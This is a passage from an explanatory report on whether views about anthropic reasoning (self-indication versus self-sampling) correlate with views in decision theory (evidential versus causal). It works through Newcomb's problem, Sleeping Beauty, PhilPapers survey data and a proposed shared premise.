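# Anthropic principles and decision theories: why views on the two may go together, and whether they should

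## The two disputes and the claimed link

Anthropic reasoning is the branch of philosophy and probability theory concerned with what a person may conclude from the fact that she exists, or from finding herself at a particular time and place. Decision theory deals with how to choose between acts when their outcomes are uncertain. Each field has a long-running dispute. In anthropic reasoning, it is over whether one's own existence favours hypotheses on which many observers share one's situation. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the view that it does. Under its best-known rival, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), such hypotheses get no extra weight. In decision theory, the dispute is over whether to choose an act for what it causes, as in causal decision theory (CDT), or for how good the news would be that one had performed it, as in evidential decision theory (EDT).

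Some people who follow both disputes think that views on them are correlated, with SIA reasoners tending to favor EDT and SSA reasoners CDT. Such a correlation would need explaining, because the two subjects seem to have little to do with each other. SIA and SSA are rules for forming new beliefs from prior beliefs and evidence, while EDT and CDT are rules for choosing an act based on beliefs and preferences. In the standard puzzle about acts, the agent has no doubt about who she is or when she is. The standard puzzle about self-location, as philosophers usually put it, doesn't involve an act.

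### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle about acts in 1960. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. Nothing the player does now can change what is in the box.

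| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Both camps recommend the act with the highest expected utility, which is an average of the values of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They part over the weights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the sum calls for the probability of a state *if* one performs an act, and philosophers can read that "if" in more than one way. Evidential decision theorists read it as ordinary conditional probability:

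$$V(A)=\sum_K P(K\mid A)\,u(A,K)$$

Here A is an act, K ranges over the ways the relevant facts might be (box full, box empty), and u(A,K) is the utility of doing A when K holds. If one dollar is one unit of utility, one-boxing scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and two-boxing scores 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. One-boxing would still score higher with a much less accurate predictor, as long as her accuracy was above 50.05 per cent.

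A causal decision theorist replies that the choice has no influence on K, so the player should hold her credence in K fixed while she compares the acts:

$$U(A)=\sum_K P(K)\,u(A,K)$$

Let p be her credence that the opaque box is full. One-boxing scores 1,000,000p. Two-boxing scores 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which equals 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing always scores 1,000 more, so she should take both boxes however confident she is that the million is there.

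Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces the causal formula to David Lewis's 1981 version. Lewis called the K's dependency hypotheses. Each one fully specifies how likely each outcome would be under each act available to the agent. Lewis's measure of how welcome a proposition is obeys the evidential formula however the possibilities are divided, including into the K's. So both theories can score an act using the same states and utilities. They differ only in the weight they give each K, which is P(K|A) in the evidential theory and P(K) in the causal theory. When acts provide no evidence about the K's, the weights are equal and the theories agree.

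That covers most of ordinary life, although the causal formula needs some care. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying. Her reasoning fails under both theories because studying affects her chance of passing, so she can't treat "I will pass" as a fixed state.

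In Newcomb's problem the player really cannot affect what is in the opaque box, and each side has a simple argument. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box went home with a million, and nearly everyone who took two went home with a thousand. Two-boxers ask the player to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants her to be rich. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend will signal "take both". The player already knows what the friend would advise, so she may as well do it. Two-boxers say the one-boxers got more money because the predictor gave them better options. The textbook chapter compares this to a game with two buttons, labelled "blonde" and "dark", in which pressing the button that matches one's hair pays a million to blondes and a thousand to everyone else. Those who press "blonde" mostly get rich, but this gives a dark-haired player no reason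 to press it.

A second case separates one-boxing from EDT. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. In the chapter's figures, smoking adds one unit of utility and cancer subtracts ten, and the agent puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. The evidential formula gives −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so EDT recommends abstaining. A causal decision theorist smokes, since she gains a unit whether or not she has the gene. Many people who like one-boxing find abstaining absurd. Some defenders of EDT answer that the agent can already feel her craving, which is the evidence about the gene, and that lighting the cigarette adds no further evidence. Others move to functional decision theory (FDT), a newer view from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on which an agent treats her choice as the output of a procedure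 and asks which output would turn out best. An FDT agent takes one box and also smokes, so one-boxing does not by itself establish that someone is an evidential decision theorist.

### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty puzzle is about self-locating belief, meaning belief about who, where or when one is. It took its present form in 2000. Winkler, in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, credits it to Adam Elga, who drew it from an example in game theory. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings feel exactly alike, and nobody tells her the day. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

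Under SIA, a person weights each way the world might be by its prior probability times the number of observers, or moments of observers, in her evidential situation. Call that number n:

$$P_{\mathrm{SIA}}(w)\propto P(w)\times n_w$$

The heads world contains one waking like Beauty's present one, and the tails world contains two. Multiplying each world's prior probability by its number of such wakings gives weights of ½ × 1 and ½ × 2, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, reaches the same figure by listing the positions Beauty might occupy: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. Each has a prior weight of ½ and she cannot tell them apart, so each gets a credence of 1/3.

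SSA needs one more ingredient, the reference class, which is the set of observers or observer-moments from which a person treats herself as drawn at random. Call its size in a given world r. What counts is the *fraction* of the class that shares her evidence:

$$P_{\mathrm{SSA}}(w)\propto P(w)\times \frac{n_w}{r_w}$$

Armstrong takes the reference class to be all the wakings in the experiment. In the heads world the only waking has Beauty's evidence, and in the tails world both wakings do. The fraction of wakings with her evidence is 1 in each world, so the probability of heads stays at its prior value of 1/2. The other half is split evenly between the two tails wakings, which get 1/4 each.

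Philosophers call people who answer 1/3 thirders and people who answer 1/2 halfers. The halfer's best argument is short. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking up tells her nothing, and she had no doubt on Sunday that a fair coin has an even chance of heads. Thirders like to repeat the experiment. In a hundred runs there will be about 150 wakings, and only about 50 of them follow heads. (Halfers answer that one should count tosses.)

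Elga's own argument relied on symmetry. If someone tells Beauty that today is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin without changing anything before then, and an untossed fair coin deserves a credence of 1/2. So "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" must have been equally probable before she heard the news. If someone instead tells her that the coin landed tails, she has no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" must also have been equally probable. These three possibilities exhaust the options, so each has probability 1/3. A halfer has to reject some part of this argument. David Lewis rejected the claim that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 once she learns it is Monday. On his view, she starts with credence 1/2 in "heads and Monday" and 1/4 in each of the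 tails possibilities, so ruling out Tuesday leaves her with credence 2/3 in heads, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Others, whom Winkler calls double-halfers, keep 1/2 both before and after the news, and must then explain why the usual rule for updating on evidence fails.

The choice also matters outside the Sleeping Beauty problem. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes a problem with accepting SIA and a problem with rejecting it. SIA treats one's existence as evidence that observers are numerous. This leads to apparently absurd results in the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, where a thinker favours a populous cosmology before anyone has gathered astronomical evidence. Without SIA, it is hard to refute the Doomsday Argument, which treats one's early place among all the humans who will ever live as evidence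 that there will not be many more.

### Why the labels fit only roughly

An SSA reasoner's credence in heads depends on the reference class. "Thirder" and "halfer" are commonly treated as other names for SIA and SSA reasoners, which is correct for the puzzle as Armstrong sets it up but may not hold for other reference classes. Suppose the class includes, besides the wakings in the experiment, 1,000 other moments of observers that exist however the coin lands and do not share Beauty's evidence. Then 1 moment in 1,001 is like hers if the coin lands heads, and 2 in 1,002 are if it lands tails. The second fraction is almost double the first, so SSA gives heads a credence of about 0.334. The minimal reference class contains only moments with exactly one's own evidence, so the fraction is always 1 and SSA leaves the prior unchanged between worlds that contain any such moment. The table gives the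 credence in heads under each rule.

| Rule | On waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA, class of all wakings in the experiment | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA, minimal class | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA, class with 1,000 further moments | about 1/3 | about 1/2 |

So an SSA reasoner can be a Lewisian halfer, a double-halfer or, for practical purposes, a thirder. The minimal reference class gives the double-halfer's answer because the Tuesday waking drops out of the class when Beauty learns that it is Monday. This differs from ruling out a possibility and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

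The mismatch also runs the other way. Elga was a thirder but conceded that Beauty gets no new information when she wakes, which would be odd if thirding were simply updating on one's existence. Small changes to the story can also make SIA irrelevant to the answer. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) splits Sleeping Beauty into several thought experiments, and in two of them the answer is the same with or without SIA (1/3 in one and 1/2 in the other).

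The term "SIA" is used in two ways. Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 book established much of the vocabulary, presented SIA as a supplement to SSA, an extra weighting by the size of the reference class. Applying both multiplies the prior by r and then by n/r. The r cancels, leaving n, which is the rule given above. Armstrong uses "SIA" for this combined rule and remarks that most discussions do the same. This report also uses "SIA" in that sense.

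### The claim, and the advice that runs against it

*every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that the views cluster. Its author tested a handful of language models on Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty and the smoking case, and remarks in passing that "the clustering of SIA with EDT/FDT and SSA with CDT is fairly strong", although the frameworks are separate in theory. The author infers that hidden assumptions lie behind the pattern and asks for more work on it.

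This is thin evidence. The post has no figures on how people combine the two views. Its observations cover seven models, all of which took one box and answered 1/3. Those that answered the smoking case chose to smoke, which puts them closer to FDT than to textbook EDT. Still, the claim is clear enough to examine: someone who accepts SIA is more likely than others to accept EDT, and someone who accepts SSA is more likely to accept CDT, because of something the paired views share.

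The formal literature supports the reverse pairing. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, used betting arguments and measures of accuracy to conclude that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists halfers. According to Armstrong, an evidential decision theorist with SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist with SIA. The post *cdt edt udt* reports a similar match between CDT with SIA and updateless decision theory, whose followers choose a whole policy in advance and stick to it. Very roughly, an evidential Beauty already counts a bet on tails twice, because her accepting it now is a sign that she accepts it at the other waking too. If she also shifts her credence toward tails, she overcounts the second waking.

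This advice has critics. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructed a set of bets on which a Beauty who follows EDT is certain to lose money, and argued that she accepts them whether she is a halfer or a thirder. Some people also deliberately hold the supposedly ill-matched views. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, for example, defends combining EDT either with SIA or with SSA using a reference class of all observer-moments.

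| | Evidential decision theory | Causal decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| **SIA** | Half of the claimed cluster; *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends it | Briggs's advice to causal decision theorists |
| **SSA** | Briggs's advice to evidential decision theorists, if the reference class is narrow | The other half of the claimed cluster |

The proviso about narrow classes is needed because Briggs advises evidential decision theorists to be halfers, and by the arithmetic above, SSA with a wide class makes Beauty very nearly a thirder. An evidentialist who adopts wide-class SSA is therefore nominally in the lower left cell but behaves, in this puzzle, like someone in the upper left cell.

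Armstrong also concludes that if the two cells on the rising diagonal generally lead to the same decisions, an onlooker who watches Beauty bet cannot work out either her anthropic view or her decision theory from the bets alone. Beauty has to tell the onlooker at least one of them.

### Three questions

Someone who says that these views go together could mean any of three things.

She could mean that the views correlate among people, so that if we sorted everyone with an opinion on both puzzles into the four cells, the upper left and lower right would hold more people than if the views were independent. This empirical claim could be true even if the views have no logical connection, because views spread through supervisors, departments and internet forums, and the same community may teach both.

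She could mean that a view in one dispute gives a reason to hold a view in the other. Briggs, for example, argues that causal decision theorists should be thirders. Such support can fall well short of proof, and it can run in only one direction. It can also go unnoticed, in which case it won't affect what people believe.

Or she could mean that a single premise entails both SIA and EDT, and perhaps that a contrary premise entails both SSA and CDT. This is the strongest reading, and the one that talk of hidden assumptions suggests. The conjunction "SIA and EDT are both true" meets it trivially, since it entails each view but explains nothing. A useful premise would have to be one that a person could state and believe before taking sides on either puzzle. It would also have to entail each view, not merely sound congenial to both, without a further assumption that supplies most of the argument.

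Almost any combination of answers to these three questions is possible. People's views on the two disputes might correlate without any premise behind the correlation, and even a good premise might not lead to one if people had not followed it through. The betting results bear on whether one view gives a reason for the other, and they could be correct even if most philosophers ignored them. Only the question about people could be answered with a questionnaire, and the same respondents would have to consider both puzzles.

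## Who holds which combination of views

The simplest test of the claimed tendency would be to ask a few hundred people about both puzzles and count how many hold each of the four combinations of views. Nobody seems to have published such a count. The LessWrong remark about clustering is its author's informal impression, and the post's seven language models can't support it because their answers don't vary enough to show a correlation.

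It could still be accurate. The closest thing to a test is a survey that asked about both puzzles, but its main results list each answer separately.

### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take a long survey in late 2020, and 1,785 of them completed it. All of them saw Newcomb's problem. The organisers gave Sleeping Beauty to a random sixth, and others came across it if they volunteered to go beyond the required fifty questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* has these totals:

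| | Newcomb's problem | Sleeping Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer | 1,071 | 429 |
| Accept or lean toward | one box: 31.2% | one-third: 27.7% |
| Accept or lean toward | two boxes: 39.0% | one-half: 18.7% |
| Other | 30.8% | 53.6% |
| Skipped, or not familiar enough | 714 | 702 |

The Newcomb column adds up to slightly more than 100 per cent because a few people endorsed more than one answer. "Other" includes people who were undecided, found the question unclear, or thought there was no fact of the matter. More than half of those who answered the Beauty question are in the "Other" group.

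Totals like these say very little about pairs. Among philosophers who took a side, about 60 per cent were thirders and 44 per cent were one-boxers. Imagine 100 philosophers who take a side on both puzzles and split in those proportions. They could pair their answers in very different ways:

| Pair of answers | Claimed link as strong as possible | No link | Opposite link as strong as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
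| One-third, one box | 44 | 26 | 4 |
| One-third, two boxes | 16 | 34 | 56 |
| One-half, one box | 0 | 18 | 40 |
| One-half, two boxes | 40 | 22 | 0 |

All three columns fit the published totals equally well.

The specialists' answers provide some evidence, but not for the claim. Among those who took a side on Beauty, 69 per cent of epistemologists were thirders, against 54 per cent of everyone else. Among those who took a side on Newcomb, 23 per cent of decision theorists were one-boxers, against 46 per cent of everyone else. With the undecided included, *2020 PhilPapers survey results* reports that 21 per cent of the 48 decision theorists chose one box and 73 per cent chose two. Specialists therefore lean toward one-third on Beauty and two boxes on Newcomb, the pairing Briggs recommends to causal decision theorists. This is weak evidence, since the epistemologists and the decision theorists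 are mostly different people, and the thirders among the epistemologists may well take one box.

The organisers also calculated correlations between answers. Their printed list of the strongest ones ranges from 0.72, between theism and a design explanation of the universe's fine-tuning, down to 0.35 in size. It does not include a correlation between Sleeping Beauty and Newcomb, so any such correlation is probably weaker than 0.35. The survey's website also lists weaker correlations. The free will page of PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, for example, has correlations as small as 0.16 with answers to other questions, so the website could include a weaker link between the two puzzles.

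Even with the full data, a modest tendency would be hard to see. Only 199 people took a side on Beauty (119 thirders and 80 halfers). In a sample of that size, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.14 in either direction 95 per cent of the time:

$$r_{\min}\approx\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{199}}\approx 0.14$$

A correlation of 0.14 is roughly what one would get if 50 per cent of thirders and 36 per cent of halfers took one box, and someone who talks to a lot of philosophers might well notice that gap. The figure of 199 is an upper limit, because some of these people took no side on Newcomb. If only 150 took a side, the threshold would rise to 0.16.

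A known correlation of about this size illustrates the difficulty. The post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* points out that among philosophers in an earlier PhilPapers survey, theists with an opinion mostly took one box while atheists leaned toward two. The correlation was 0.125, which was clearly distinguishable from chance with 655 pairs of answers but would not have been with 199. A survey would need about 400 people willing to take a side on both puzzles to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14.

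An easier option is to use the answers that some respondents have made public. One such page, PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, lists its owner as leaning toward one box in Newcomb's problem. Someone could go through the public pages by hand and count how many respondents hold each of the four combinations of views. The sample would be small, though, and philosophers who publish their answers may not be typical of all philosophers with views on these questions.

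### Why the answers are poor proxies for the theories

The claim is about theories, and the survey asked for verdicts on two stories. The fit is loose on both sides.

For Sleeping Beauty, as explained earlier, thirders need not accept SIA and SSA reasoners need not be halfers.

People's choices in Newcomb's problem don't reliably show which decision theory they hold. Followers of functional decision theory take one box but reject evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists can also have causal reasons to take one box, for instance if they think they may be the predictor's simulation of the player. Ellery Eells argued that a self-aware evidential decision theorist takes both boxes, because she already knows the motives that the predictor relied on and learns nothing more from her act.

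The simplest causal reason is a belief that the choice affects the prediction. The usual story rules this out, but readers may not believe the story, or may not think that such an accurate predictor could work any other way. Very little belief is needed. Suppose a causal decision theorist has credence q that her choice reaches back and influences the prediction. If it does, one-boxing brings her $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000, using the 99 per cent predictor from before. If it doesn't, two-boxing brings her $1,000 more. One-boxing then has the higher expected value when

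$$979{,}000\,q > 1{,}000\,(1-q),\quad\text{that is, when } q>\tfrac{1}{980}.$$

So a strict causal decision theorist will take one box if her credence in backward causation is just over one in a thousand. She and a two-boxer may agree completely about decision theory and disagree about physics, or about how literally to take a thought experiment. A commenter on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* describes a related ambiguity. The commenter thinks that people should obviously take one box unless they can fool the predictor, and that most versions of the question therefore amount to asking whether they think they can.

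Non-philosophers' answers are especially weak evidence that they favour a particular theory. When Martin Gardner wrote about Newcomb's problem in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in their choice, and 483 (74 per cent) took one box. That was in 1974, before philosophers had worked out causal decision theory in detail, so few of these readers can have been choosing between it and a rival theory. They may have trusted the predictor's record, suspected some hidden influence, or just wanted the million.

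Noise of this kind normally hides a correlation. Suppose that on each puzzle one person in five, independently of everything else, gives the answer that does not match her theory, and that people split evenly on both theories and both answers. The errors on each puzzle then multiply the correlation by 0.6. A true correlation of 0.4 between the theories, which would be large by the standards of this survey, would shrink to 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.14 between the answers, about the smallest that a sample of 199 people could reveal. A null result from the PhilPapers data would therefore be only weak evidence about how the theories correlate. A better questionnaire would also ask about the smoking case and whether respondents think the choice in Newcomb's problem can affect the prediction.

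### Some authors and where they fall

Philosophers who have written on both subjects leave less room for guessing, because they give their reasons.

David Lewis, a two-boxer as well as a halfer, is the clearest case in the lower right cell, SSA with CDT. (He did not describe himself as a follower of SSA, but his credences fit it.)

At least two people plausibly belong in the upper left cell, SIA with EDT. Joe Carlsmith has argued at length that SIA is better than SSA, and is sympathetic to EDT. Terence Horgan's answers fit the cell, since he is a thirder and a one-boxer, but his argument for one-boxing is at most close to the textbook evidential one. He relied on a reading of "if I took both boxes" on which the past prediction would have been different too, so a player who imagines taking both boxes should imagine the opaque one empty.

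John Leslie is an exception to the pattern. He is one of the best-known defenders of the Doomsday Argument, which SIA would undercut, and he is also a one-boxer. His views are therefore closer to SSA with EDT than to either half of the claimed cluster.

None of the four is in the remaining cell, SIA with CDT, but only because of which four are listed. In the imaginary group of 100 philosophers above, at least 16 answer both one-third and two boxes, however the answers pair up.

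Three of the four authors fit the claim, if Horgan counts, but this is only weak support for it. If the two views were unrelated, a philosopher picked at random would fit the claim about 49 per cent of the time, and at least three out of four would fit in about 30 per cent of such lists. This list also includes only authors who wrote memorably about both subjects, and they may be unusually keen to make their views cohere, or unusually willing to defend strange ones. Leslie's case does show that someone who has thought hard about both subjects can hold a mixed combination.

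Lewis and Horgan had both published on Newcomb's problem by the early 1980s, long before Elga's version of Sleeping Beauty appeared, so their views on Sleeping Beauty did not lead them to take one box or two. If their views on the two problems are connected, either their decision theory influenced their anthropics or both came from some earlier commitment.

### Shared communities

People usually hear about these puzzles from a teacher or on a forum, often with a recommended answer attached.

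Communities differ on Newcomb's problem. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that in the 2012 survey of LessWrong users, 726 people took one box and 78 took two. One-boxers were therefore 90 per cent of those who chose, compared with 44 per cent of academic philosophers and under a quarter of academic decision theorists. *2020 PhilPapers survey results* calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong".

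A gap this wide can create a correlation when someone pools the communities. Suppose that 44 of 100 academic philosophers take one box and 60 are thirders, while 90 of 100 forum users take one box and 90 are thirders (the thirder figure for the forum is invented). Suppose also that the two answers are unrelated within each group. In the combined group, about 72 per cent of thirders take one box, compared with 53 per cent of halfers. The correlation is about 0.17, which is larger than the 0.14 that the survey could just detect, even though thirders and halfers within each group are equally likely to take one box. An observer who reads both the journals and the forum could easily form the impression reported in the LessWrong post.

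The reason the communities differ is less clear. The commenter on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* considers two possibilities: LessWrong may influence what people think about the problem, or the kind of people who like LessWrong may prefer one box in any case. The first seems likely to be at least part of the explanation, since Yudkowsky, who founded the site, has argued there for one-boxing for years. The second is hard to rule out. The same uncertainty applies to academics, because a graduate course in decision theory may turn students into two-boxers, or one-boxers may dislike the subject and leave it. If people do join communities that suit their existing views, a version of the hidden-premise idea may still be right, because the temperament that draws them to a community could include a philosophical assumption that bears on both puzzles.

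Two kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations. The first is a correlation *within* a community. If thirders take one box more often than halfers among LessWrong users alone, and also among academics alone, community membership can't be the whole cause. The second is how people change their minds. If a single premise supports both views, someone who gives it up should tend to change their view on both puzzles, while someone who merely picked up both views from their community has no reason to change them together. People who have changed their minds may be hard to find, however. Among philosophers whom PhilPapers surveyed in both 2009 and 2020, the share of one-boxers went from 23.1 to 21.7 per cent and the share of two-boxers from 35.0 to 33.5 per cent, although switches in opposite directions could cancel out in these totals.

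## The proposal that both views treat facts about oneself as evidence

If a single premise supports both SIA and EDT, the most likely candidate is that facts about oneself are evidence about the world. An SIA reasoner treats her own existence as evidence that there are many observers like her. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist treats her own act as evidence of what the predictor did earlier. SSA and CDT would then go together because their followers don't let such facts change the probabilities.

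### The formal parallel

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and a million people if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a closed room that looks like all the others and knows how the machine works. Under SIA, a person in one of these rooms weights each world by P(w) × n, its prior probability times the number of people in it who could be her. Heads gets ½ × 1 and tails gets ½ × 1,000,000, so she is 99.9999 per cent sure of tails. Under SSA, with the created people as the reference class, her credence in tails stays at ½ because everyone in either world shares her evidence.

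Now take a player in Newcomb's problem who has not made up her mind and thinks the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, she has a 0.99 chance of taking one box if it is full and a 0.01 chance if it is empty. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each state K, given that she performs the act A of taking one box:

$$P(K\mid A)=\frac{P(K)\,P(A\mid K)}{P(A)}\propto P(K)\times P(A\mid K)$$

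So here too she multiplies a prior by a factor and rescales, which gives a probability of 0.99 that the box is full. EDT uses that figure to value one-boxing, while CDT uses the prior of 1/2.

| | Creation by coin toss | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Heads; tails | Box empty; box full |
| Prior probabilities | 1/2; 1/2 | 1/2; 1/2 |
| Fact about oneself | I exist | I take one box |
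| Multiply by | 1; 1,000,000 | 0.01; 0.99 |
| Result | 0.000001; 0.999999 | 0.01; 0.99 |
| Rule that uses the result | SIA | EDT |
| Rule that keeps the prior | SSA | CDT |

The standard objections to SIA and EDT also look alike. The best-known objection to SIA is the presumptuous philosopher, which Nick Bostrom pressed in *Anthropic Bias*. In the version in *anthropic reasoning intro notes on bostrom*, physicists in the year 2100 have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates, which they find equally plausible. The first implies a trillion trillion observers and the second a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will rule out one of the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second is already about a trillion times more likely. Neal points out that a philosopher like this would ignore almost any experiment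 that went against her. If the experiment has one chance in a million of giving the wrong answer, a result against the second theory divides its odds by a million, which still leaves odds of a million to one in its favour.

Critics of EDT tell a similar story about someone who gives up smoking to get good news about her genes. In both stories, a person uses a fact about herself to draw a conclusion about something she can't observe or influence, and onlookers feel that she has reached it too easily.

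### The argument in three premises

The argument from evidential weight needs three premises:

1. A fact about oneself supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis would lead one to expect it, just as any other fact does.
2. One's own existence is more to be expected in a world with more people in one's situation, in proportion to their number.
3. One should value an act using the probabilities one would have after learning that one had performed it.

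The first two premises give SIA, and the first and third give EDT. *Egan and Agents* describes the core intuition of EDT similarly: an agent should use her total evidence, including the evidence her own actions will convey.

Only the first premise appears in both derivations. The argument can explain the claimed cluster only if that premise provides most of the support for both conclusions and followers of SSA and CDT reject it.

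### Causal decision theorists accept the evidence

Even causal decision theorists think that a player's own act is evidence about the prediction. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, notes that the two theories agree about what an act is evidence for but disagree about how to evaluate the act. For example, suppose a player has taken only the opaque box and, before she opens it, someone offers to sell her a ticket that pays $100 if the box is full. She will pay up to $99 for the ticket whichever theory she holds. If she took both boxes, she will pay no more than $1.

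Lewis agreed that acts bear news, and he deliberately left that news out of his calculation. He explained that his formula uses the unconditional probability of each state because any difference between that and the probability given the act is the "news-bearing aspect of the options that we meant to suppress" (quoted in Price 2011, *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*).

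In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment describes the dispute as one about supposition. An evidential decision theorist values an act by what she would believe if she *learned* that she had performed it, while a causal decision theorist values it, roughly, by what she thinks *would* happen if she performed it.

SIA has nothing to say about this choice, since nobody decides whether to exist by first supposing it. A person can use SIA to set her probabilities for the states and then hold them fixed while she compares acts:

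$$U(A)=\sum_K P_{\mathrm{SIA}}(K)\,u(A,K)$$

She will take both boxes, and her views are consistent. To get her from SIA to EDT, someone has to persuade her of the third premise, which is more or less EDT itself.

Some philosophers do argue for part of that premise, but their arguments have no obvious connection with anthropics. Kment discusses a bet that Arif Ahmed devised for an agent who is certain that determinism is true. She must either raise her arm or keep it down. The bet is on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together made it inevitable that she would keep it down.

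| | Inevitable that she keeps it down | Not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

She can't influence the past or the laws, and raising her arm pays $9 more in either column, so the usual causal formula tells her to raise it. But she also knows that she will lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she keeps it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down. On Kment's theory, an agent should value her options by EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine what she does, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the two values, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is. How much weight she should give EDT therefore depends on what she thinks about determinism, which has no bearing on whether SIA is true.

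### Self-sampling reasoners use facts about themselves too

SSA fits the proposal no better. It leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 in the creation example only because the people there know nothing about themselves except that they exist. Suppose the rooms are numbered from 1 and one person finds she is in room 1. Under SSA, this was certain to happen to her if the coin landed heads and had one chance in a million if it landed tails, so she becomes almost sure of heads. Someone in the same room who reasons by SIA returns to 1/2, since there is exactly one person in room 1 whichever way the coin landed.

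| Credence in tails | On waking | On finding that she is in room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.999999 | 1/2 |
| SSA, class of all created people | 1/2 | 0.000001 |

Both reasoners divide their odds on tails by a million when they see the number, so they agree about how much evidence it provides. They disagree about whether existing was evidence. The SSA reasoner ends up with the extreme belief, and the SIA reasoner ends up with the same belief as someone who ignored anthropics. The Doomsday Argument has the same form, with one's birth rank among humans in place of the room number.

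SSA also faces a version of the presumptuous philosopher problem. Suppose two theories agree on how many observers share our situation, but the second adds a trillion times as many observers in situations unlike ours. An SIA reasoner finds the theories equally likely, but an SSA reasoner who counts all observers in her reference class is nearly certain that the second is false. She could tell physicists to cancel an experiment designed to decide between them.

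Neal discusses an astronomical theory with the same structure as the numbered rooms. In 1983 Marochnik proposed that planets like the earth form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, a region that might hold between 1 and 10 per cent of the places where they could otherwise form. Suppose the figure is 1 per cent, and the theory is otherwise as plausible as one on which such planets can form anywhere. Under SIA, someone who does not yet know where the sun is will give odds of 100 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, because it implies a hundredth as many observers. If she then learns that the sun is in the special region, her odds return to even. Under SSA, her odds are even before she learns this and 100 to 1 in favour of the theory afterwards.

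Neal uses this case to defend SIA against the charge of presumption. Neal supposes that a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. Those in the sun's atmosphere discover humans on a nearby planet before anyone knows where the sun is. Their discovery is ordinary evidence that planets are common, because it is a hundred times more likely on the rival theory than on Marochnik's. They therefore put the odds at 100 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, the same odds that a human who uses SIA would reach. The beings and the humans can share everything they know, so it would be odd for them to disagree.

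Neal acknowledges that the defence has limits. If humans and star-beings all use SSA with a reference class that includes both, they also agree with each other, though on different odds. Neal also draws no clear conclusion about theories that differ over the size of the universe, such as the two in Bostrom's story. Accepting the verdict in that story still requires some independent confidence in SIA.

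### Whether existence is ordinary evidence

SIA and SSA disagree about whether bare existence is evidence, so the proposal might be restated as a claim about that alone. But the two factors in the formal parallel are different kinds of number. P(A|K) is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, so it can't be greater than 1. The factor n is the number of people, which is a million in the tails world.

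Sometimes one can turn the count into a likelihood. Neal gives the example of a sailor who visits two women in different ports, both of whom want a child by him. He tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. A child of his, who does not know the order either, asks how the coin landed. Her mother had a 1/2 chance of having a child by him on heads and was certain to have one on tails, so the child's credence in heads should be 1/3. Her existence is evidence in the ordinary sense, because a particular woman, her mother, might not have had her.

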